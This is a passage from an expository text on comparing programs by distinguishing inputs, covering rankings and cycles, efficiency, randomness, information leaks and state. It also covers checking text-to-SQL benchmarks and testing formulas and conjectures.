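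For pass/fail tests, if P is right on every input where Q is right, no input can favour Q over P. Otherwise, Q is right and P is wrong on some input, and the collection contains such an input.

The lists [2, −5, 3, 4], [1, 2] and [−3, −1] are enough to compare A, B and C. Together they favour A over B, A over C, B over A, B over C and C over A, and no input favours C over B. B therefore dominates C, and neither A nor B dominates the other, both on these three lists and on all possible lists. In general, though, the judge can't be sure that the collection is complete, because there may be a missing input that nobody has found.

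Bucci, Pollack and de Jong (2004), in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure*, use the results to sort tests into lines from easy to hard. Any program that fails a test on a line also fails the harder tests on that line. In the example, [1, 2] and [2, −5, 3, 4] belong on one line, because only C fails the first while B and C both fail the second. The list [−3, −1] needs its own line, because only A fails it. The two lines correspond to two skills, finding the best segment and handling negative numbers. If all the tests fit on one line, no two programs are incomparable, so there can't be a cycle. The tests for P, Q and R need three lines, because each program fails a test that the other two pass.

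### Choosing a remedy

A judge who finds a cycle has three main options. The table shows what each gives for the two examples:

| Method | A, B and C | P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Run every program on all the inputs found and count passes | A and B tie, C is last | all three tie |
| Keep every program that no other dominates | A and B | all three |
| Compare success rates on a fixed distribution of inputs | A, for random three-element lists of 1s and −1s | the program whose failing input is rarest |

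Pooling the inputs usually takes the least effort, since running a program tends to take much less than asking a judge. With 25 programs and one input for each of the 300 pairs, it takes 7,500 runs. If every input has only one right output and the judge has already identified it, no further judging is needed. But a wrong answer from the judge now affects every program's score, and no cycle will appear to reveal the mistake.

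Finding the same bug repeatedly can also change the ranking. With three more lists of negative numbers, B would pass five of the six inputs, C four and A two, so C would rank above A.

Extra copies of the same kind of input don't affect which programs dominate which, so the second method would still keep A and B. But it may keep too many programs, especially in a varied pool, because more pairs turn out to be incomparable as the judge adds inputs.

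A fixed distribution of inputs can usually produce a single winner, and the proof for pass/fail tests applies to it with probabilities as the weights. Choosing the distribution requires knowing how people will use the program. The judge should also test every program on the same sample, because if each pair gets its own random sample, chance differences between the samples can create a cycle even when the programs' true success rates are in a clear order.

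## Which differences in quality can no single input show?

Suppose someone rewrites program D with clearer variable names and a comment on each step. The new version is easier to read, but it returns the same output as D on every list, so no input can show that it is better. Other differences appear when the programs run, but only if the judge looks at several inputs, several runs or a sequence of actions.

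| Difference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Readability and ease of change | people reading or changing the code |
| How running time grows | inputs of increasing size |
| How often a random program gives each output | many runs on the same input |
| Whether a program runs forever | a proof |
| Whether a program leaks a secret | two runs that differ only in the secret |
| Behaviour that depends on earlier actions | a sequence of actions and a known starting state |

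### Readability and ease of change

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that APEL, their system for choosing database queries, can only narrow the candidates down to queries that compute the same function, even if people answer every question correctly. Choosing among those takes another criterion, such as efficiency or readability.

We can compare how readable two programs are by giving each to a different group of programmers, asking what it returns on [3, 3, −1], and measuring how long they take and how often they are right. We can compare how easy the programs are to change by asking for a specific change, such as also returning the position where the best segment starts. The choice of change matters, as the choice of input did for A and B, because one program may be easier to extend in this way but harder to adapt to lists that don't fit in memory.

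### Speed

One input can show that a program misses a time limit, but it can't show how the running time grows. Suppose one program takes 1,000*n* steps on a list of *n* elements and another takes *n*² steps. With 100 elements, the *n*² program is ten times as fast. With 1,000 elements they are equal, and with 10,000 the *n*² program takes ten times as long.

Tests written to check correctness often use inputs too small to show differences in efficiency. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a recursive Fibonacci program with a loop. The change makes almost no difference for the 3rd number, but the gap between the two programs is about a million times larger for the 40th.

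Large inputs don't always make a program slow, though. One of their examples is a program that decides whether *ax* + *by* = *c* has a solution in non-negative whole numbers by trying values of *x* and *y* up to 10,000. With the largest allowed values, *a* = *b* = 100 and *c* = 10,000, it can stop as soon as it tries *x* = 0 and *y* = 100. With *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = 9,999, there is no solution, so it has to keep searching.

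Yang, Wang and colleagues built a system called WEDGE to find slow inputs of this kind:

1. WEDGE runs a program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one fast and one slow.
2. A language model compares how often each line of code ran and writes a condition that should hold in slow runs, such as "the list is in descending order".
3. WEDGE adds a check for this condition to the program as a new branch, which gives a coverage-guided fuzzer a reason to look for inputs that meet it.
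4. After discarding inputs that are probably invalid, WEDGE keeps the ten slowest for each program.

The experiment used 33,020 C++ programs for 154 contest problems. On average, the new inputs made the programs run 363 times slower than the CodeContests tests did, but the median slowdown was only 1.65 times. So a minority of programs with severe weaknesses account for most of the average. Simply asking a language model to write a generator of slow inputs gave an average slowdown of 275 times and a median of 1.52.

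The choice of inputs also affected comparisons between programs. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested programs that a language model had rewritten to make them faster. When they counted processor instructions, only 4.4% of the programs improved by at least 10% on the CodeContests tests, compared with 30.4% on WEDGE's inputs. When they measured running time instead, the figures were 56.5% and 60.9%, so the choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of inputs.

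A claim about growth requires a generator that can produce an input of any requested size. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes such generators. They are also useful because a large input may be too long for the model to write out itself, as *TRACE* (2025) points out. One program examined in *ShadowProbe* removes characters from the front of a string one at a time, and each removal copies the rest of the string. Emptying a string of 1,000 characters this way requires copying about 500,000 characters, and emptying one of 2,000 requires copying about two million. Doubling the size quadruples the work, which is the sign of quadratic growth.

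ShadowProbe runs a program three times at each input size, fits a curve to the times, and classifies the growth as low (at most *n* log *n*), polynomial or exponential. On 281 functions from Python's email module, it found 49 of the 69 that reviewers had identified as growing too fast, and wrongly flagged 27 others. When it classified the functions without timing them, it found only 5. In five large software projects, it found 162 problems, of which the maintainers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41.

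Measurements at a few sizes don't prove what happens at larger ones. An older tool tested a program for the travelling salesman problem on sizes up to 7 and classified its growth as polynomial. ShadowProbe tested sizes up to 22 and correctly classified the growth as exponential. The judge needs a proof based on the code to be certain about every size.

### Random choices

One randomized program can be better than another even when every output of both is acceptable. Suppose the task is to shuffle a list so that every order is equally likely. One program does this correctly. The other goes through the list and swaps each element with the one at a random position, possibly its own, which can make some orders more likely than others.

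For [1, 2, 3], the faulty program makes three choices with three options each, so there are 27 equally likely sequences of choices, which can't divide evenly among the six possible orders. Three orders each come up 5 times in 27 (18.5%), and the other three each come up 4 times in 27 (14.8%). A fair shuffle would produce each order 16.7% of the time.

No single run can reveal the bias, because both programs can return all six orders of the list [1, 2, 3]. With a standard statistical test, the judge needs about 1,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, and every run can use that same list.

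### Programs that may never stop

A run sometimes contains proof that the program will never stop, even though waiting alone can't confirm it. Take a program that halves a number *n* if it is even, replaces it with 3*n* − 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 5, it goes through 14, 7, 20 and 10 and returns to 5. Each step depends only on the current number, so the program will repeat these five numbers forever, and anyone can check this from the list. But a program can also run forever without repeating itself, for example by counting upwards, and then the judge needs a different argument.

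### Leaks of secret information

Suppose two programs check passwords, and both reject every wrong guess. The first compares the guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first difference. The second always compares every letter. An attacker who can measure how long the first program takes can work out the password one letter at a time.

A run that makes three comparisons on the guess "cat" doesn't show a leak, because the safe program would also make three. To expose the leak, the judge has to keep the guess and change the password. The unsafe program compares three letters when the password is "car" but only one when it is "dog", so what the attacker can observe depends on the password.

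Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties* in a 2010 paper. A judge can check an ordinary requirement, such as "never accept a wrong password", on each run separately, but a hyperproperty concerns a set of runs taken together. Two runs are enough to refute the claim that the program doesn't leak, but a judge must reason about every such pair to prove it.

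We can turn this back into an ordinary test by writing a program that takes one guess and two passwords, runs the password checker on both, and reports whether the number of comparisons differs. The input ("cat", "car", "dog") then distinguishes the two checkers. This method doesn't work for every hyperproperty. For example, no finite number of slow runs can refute a claim about the average response time over infinitely many runs, because the remaining runs may be fast enough to bring the average down.

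### Software that remembers

Many programs keep information from one action to the next. Suppose a waiting-list program should serve people in the order they arrived, but a faulty version serves the latest arrival first. Both versions serve Ann if we add only her and then serve someone, but if we add Ann, add Ben and then serve someone, the correct version serves Ann and the faulty one serves Ben. The distinguishing input is the whole sequence of three actions, starting from an empty list.

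The starting state is part of the input too. If Carl is already waiting, adding Ann and serving someone is enough to distinguish the versions. Other programs depend on the date, files or replies from a network. A calendar might fail only on 29 February, so a tester has to record the date or set it.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions, there are 100 million sequences of eight. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model. The paper acknowledges that the fuzzer doesn't explicitly model a program's state and may therefore be less effective on programs with complex state. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes another approach, for network software, in which a language model extracts a protocol's rules so that a fuzzer can explore sequences of messages.

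Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen exclude programs with state from ExPairT-LLM. They also exclude programs that take no input, such as one that looks up fixed settings, and programs that give no explicit output. A tester can sometimes still compare such programs with a test case by treating the settings as an input or any stored data as an output.

### Database queries

A database query is easy to test this way because it returns a result for any database with the right tables and columns. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (Miao, Roy and Yang, 2019) uses distinguishing databases to show students what is wrong with their queries. In one exercise, students must find everyone who registered for exactly one computer science course. One student's query instead finds everyone who registered for at least one.

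The example database has 11 rows, but three are enough to show the mistake: one for Mary and one for each of two computer science courses she takes. The correct query returns nothing and the student's query returns Mary. Miao and colleagues find such examples by removing rows from a larger database, so the names and values stay familiar. The smaller database must still be valid, so if they remove a student, they can't keep that student's registrations. Finding the smallest example is NP-hard in general, so they use a solver. They report that students in an undergraduate course did better on their homework when they used the tool.

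Researchers also use this method to check benchmarks. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for systems that turn questions into SQL queries, has a human-written reference query for each question. It counts a generated query as correct if it returns the same rows as the reference query on one fixed database. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) took the queries that passed this test and searched for other databases, with up to five rows per table, on which the results differed.

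The SpotIt evaluation covered ten systems and 1,533 questions. When SpotIt found a distinguishing database, it took less than four seconds on average. Counting the queries for which it found one as wrong lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the first-place system fell to third.

The systems were not necessarily that much worse. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for one system and found that the generated query was the main problem in only 26% of them. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong. One reference query was meant to find patients with an abnormal test result by excluding two normal values, "-" and "+-", but it combined the conditions incorrectly and excluded only "-". On the official database, it happened to return the same date of birth as the correct query.

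On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test, but SpotIt separated each system's query from the reference query. The reference query was faulty on 31 of these questions, 3 questions were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only 2. So a distinguishing database is a reason to recheck the question, but the reference query can't be used to decide which query is right.

*SynSQL* (2026) generates new test databases and treats lower accuracy as a sign that a database is better at exposing mistakes. However, accuracy would also fall if a database exposed mistakes in the reference queries.

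SpotIt can also miss differences. Suppose one query finds customers with at least ten orders and another finds customers with at least eleven. If the table of orders has at most five rows, neither query returns anyone. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) notes that a limited search can't give a guarantee for databases of every size, even when it uses a solver. SpotIt could analyse more than 93% of the relevant queries for each system on BIRD, but only 51% to 61% on a harder benchmark, Spider 2.0, mainly because many of the queries there used features it didn't support.

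### Text patterns, formulas and conjectures

A *regular expression* is a pattern that accepts some pieces of text and rejects others, so any piece of text can serve as an input. Suppose two patterns are meant to match years. One accepts any four digits, and the other accepts only years that start with 19 or 20. The text "1815" distinguishes them because only the first accepts it, and anyone who knows what the pattern is for can say whether it should accept that year. Zhong and colleagues also tried APEL on regular expressions, with simulated judges.

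For regular expressions in the strict mathematical sense, software can always find a distinguishing text or prove that there is none, because it can convert each expression into a finite automaton. But the automaton can be exponentially larger than the expression, and many programming languages add features that finite automata can't represent.

A formula's input is a set of values for its variables. Suppose two people propose 1.8*C* + 32 and 2*C* + 30 for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both give 50 at 10 degrees, but at 100 degrees they give 212 and 230. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, or 212 degrees Fahrenheit, at normal pressure, so the second formula is wrong.

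A mathematical conjecture can be tested in the same way if it makes a claim about every case and we can check the cases one at a time. Place *n* points on a circle, connect every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside the circle. (No three lines may cross at the same point inside it.) For one to five points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹. A rival formula is

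*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1.

The formulas agree up to five points. For six, 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives 32 and the other formula gives 31. A careful drawing has 31 regions, which refutes 2ⁿ⁻¹. The other formula is correct, but this count doesn't prove it, because a proof must cover every *n*.

A single example would prove the claim that an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) exists, but no single number could refute it. No single number could prove or refute the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

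### Essays, plans and designs

An essay usually can't be run on a test input. A judge can check one of its facts, but that tests only one sentence, and a rival essay may not mention the subject. Even if both essays discuss the same fact and only one gets it right, the other may have the better argument. Similarly, a poster design may pass a check that another design fails and still be the worse of the two.

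People can carry out a plan, as a computer can run a program, but a town with two plans for reviving its high street can normally follow only one of them. It won't learn what the other would have done under the same conditions. The result may also depend as much on the weather or the wider economy as on the plan.

Parts of a plan or design may still be testable. If two shops write refund rules, we can compare how they apply to a customer who returns a gift after 31 days without a receipt. Engineers can simulate two bridge designs under the same load and see which one fails. The load is then a distinguishing input, although the result is only as reliable as the simulation and doesn't cover cost or appearance.
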